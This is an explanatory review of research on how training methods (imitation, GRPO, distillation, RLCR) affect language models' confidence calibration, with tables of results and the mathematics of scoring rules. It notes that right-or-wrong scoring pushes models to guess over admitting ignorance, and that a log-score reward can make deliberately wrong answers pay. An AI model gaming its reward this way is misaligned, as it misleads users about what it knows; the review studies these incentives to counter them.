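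The researchers measured confidence by how strongly the model's next-token probabilities favoured a few tokens over the rest. They used it for a different purpose at each stage:

- Before reasoning, they checked whether confidence at the first token predicted which problems the model would solve.
- During reasoning, they stopped solutions when confidence over a recent stretch of text fell too low.
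- After reasoning, they took a vote among only the most confident 10% of solutions and compared it with a vote among all of them.

| Training | Before: AUROC | During: AIME 2024 accuracy, all tokens → 30% of tokens | After: accuracy, all vote → most confident 10% vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 0.594 | – | 46.2% → 46.4% |
| Imitation | 0.526 | 18.8% → 26.9% | 59.8% → 54.4% |
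| GRPO | 0.320 | 21.6% → 22.9% | 57.4% → 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 20.8% → 26.5% | 58.5% → 53.5% |

The first and last columns are averages over four sets of maths problems. Distillation gave the most useful confidence before reasoning, imitation gained the most from early stopping on AIME 2024, and GRPO gave the most useful confidence after the solutions were complete. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, so the differences in the middle column are uncertain.

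GRPO's AUROC of 0.320, the lowest in the table, means that the model was usually more confident on problems it went on to fail than on those it solved. Its confidence still contained information about difficulty, and reversing the ranking would give an AUROC of 0.680, which is better than distillation's. However, a developer would need problems with known answers to discover that the ranking should be reversed.

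The weak result for imitation after reasoning fits the argument about copied style. The model trained only on correct solutions from one teacher. Li and colleagues suggest that it writes in the style of those solutions whether or not its own solution is right, so its average confidence in right and wrong solutions overlaps. With distillation, confidence even became higher for wrong solutions than for right ones towards the end.

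The researchers then tried measuring confidence only in the part of the solution where it had been most reliable. This raised GRPO's best average to 63.5%, but imitation and distillation still did better with an ordinary vote. They had chosen these parts using AIME 2024, one of the four test sets.

### Why right-or-wrong scoring favours guessing

Right-or-wrong rewards make token probabilities overconfident, and they also favor guessing over admitting ignorance. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, a guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* on average, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right does better on average than abstaining.

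Kalai and colleagues prove that when abstaining earns no credit, it is never the best choice, whatever the model believes about the question. Each answer key the model considers possible gives full credit to at least one answer, so some answer must have a positive expected score.

Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions and has a one-in-ten chance of guessing each of the others correctly. At one point per correct answer, it scores 64 on average if it guesses and 60 if it abstains on the questions it doesn't know, so guessing scores higher even though it produces an average of 36 wrong answers. With a penalty of 3 points for each wrong answer, guessing would score −44 on average and abstaining would still score 60.

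In a talk on the work of Kalai and colleagues, co-author Santosh Vempala proposed scoring of this second kind, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and a negative score for an error. The penalty sets how confident the model should be before it answers. A penalty of 3 points, for example, makes answering worthwhile only if the model is more than 75% confident.

Public tests rarely give credit for expressing uncertainty. Among the influential tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, only WildBench gave any, and it gave very little. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists GPQA, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam among the tests that give none. A developer who trains with the same scoring, or picks the model that scores highest on these tests, will favour guessing.

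Supervised fine-tuning doesn't have this flaw. If the demonstrations include "I don't know", fine-tuning teaches the model to write it, although the model may learn to write it on the wrong questions. Changing the reward can also remove the flaw. Kang and colleagues found that their models learned to guess or abstain depending on the score for abstaining.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" can greatly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models. Training the models to imitate some abstentions first could help them abstain on more of the questions where they should, since a model that never writes "I don't know" never earns the reward for it.

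### Rewarding accurate confidence

RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, goes further and scores the confidence a model states. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model write an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. The reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

where *c* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the Brier score of that single answer. A right answer with 100% confidence earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 1. With 50% confidence, the scores are 0.75 and −0.25.

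If an answer has probability *p* of being right and the model states confidence *q*, the expected reward is 2*pq* − *q*². This is highest when *q* equals *p*, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 70%, stating 70% gives an average reward of 0.49, while stating 100% gives 0.40. When *q* equals *p*, the expected reward is *p*², which rises with *p*, so the model should still choose the answer most likely to be right.

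That last property depends on the Brier score. The log score is also a proper scoring rule, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* explains that its unlimited penalty can give the model an incentive to answer wrong on purpose. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 has no calibration penalty and earns 0. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with honest confidence, earns an average of 0.5 for correctness and loses 0.69 for calibration, leaving −0.19. Under the log score, the model earns more by being deliberately wrong whenever its chance of being right is below about 65%. Under the Brier score, an answer with probability *p* of being right and honest confidence earns *p*² on average, which is never less than the 0 for a deliberately wrong answer.

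Under RLCR, the best confidence for a model to state depends on how often its own answers are right, which it can't learn by copying an expert. CaOPD provides the same information through imitation, without a reward. It measures the model's success rate and trains the model to state that number. Both methods need a way to check the model's answers.

Researchers disagree about whether RLCR makes models less accurate. Damani and colleagues report that it improved calibration on their benchmarks without lowering accuracy. But the CaOPD researchers found that Qwen3-8B was about 15 points less accurate in chemistry with RLCR than with CaOPD. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLCR's Brier penalty, because CaOPD also used a teacher that saw successful solutions. A fairer test would compare RLCR with the same training using a reward based only on correctness.

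*RL-ARC* (2026) also subtracts a Brier score from the reward for correctness, and uses the confidence the model states in its reasoning. Its goal is to improve calibration "without substantially sacrificing accuracy", which allows a small loss of accuracy.

The formula itself could be one cause of such a loss. If a calibrated model raises its chance of solving a hard problem from 10% to 20%, its expected reward rises by only 0.03, compared with 0.10 under a right-or-wrong reward. If the chance rises from 80% to 90%, the expected reward rises by 0.17. RLCR may therefore do less to improve a model on problems it usually fails, even though the answer most likely to be correct always has the highest expected reward.

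### Where the results still conflict

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what the researchers measured and what the models copied.

| Study | What confidence meant | Who wrote the training answers | Length of the answers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yaldiz and colleagues | Probability of the final letter or label | Dataset authors, for imitation | One letter or label | Imitation much better calibrated than GRPO, which reasoned first |
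| Xie and colleagues | Probability of a label, or of "Yes" to whether an answer is correct | Dataset authors for labels; the model itself for maths and trivia | One word for labels and verdicts; longer for maths | Imitation best on ECE and AUROC |
| *Confident in a Confidence Score* | Twelve scores, judged by how well they rank answers | Dataset authors | From a short phrase to a worked solution | Imitation's effect varied by task and model |
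| Li and colleagues | How concentrated the token probabilities were | A larger model, for imitation | Long reasoning | Best method depended on the stage |
| Damani and colleagues | A stated number | The model itself, with a reward | An answer with a confidence | Calibrated confidence; cost in accuracy disputed |

GRPO's confidence after reasoning was nearly useless in the first study but the most useful in the fourth. Yaldiz and colleagues measured it at the final answer letter, while Li and colleagues averaged it over the whole solution. Signs of doubt during the reasoning could disappear by the time the model writes its answer, but nobody has compared the two measures on the same models.

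It is also unclear whether right-or-wrong rewards would make a well-calibrated model overconfident. Yaldiz and colleagues expect they would, because each reward for a right answer raises that answer's probability further. Neither their experiment nor the one in *Know When You're Wrong* tests this, because the models in both were overconfident from the start.

None of the four comparisons tested whether a model wrote words like "probably" when its answers were less likely to be correct. They all calculated confidence from token probabilities or repeated answers, which readers don't see. To compare how the two kinds of training affect written hedges, researchers would have to train one copy of a base model on an expert's hedged answers and another with a reward for accurate hedges, then test both on questions the base model could and couldn't answer correctly.
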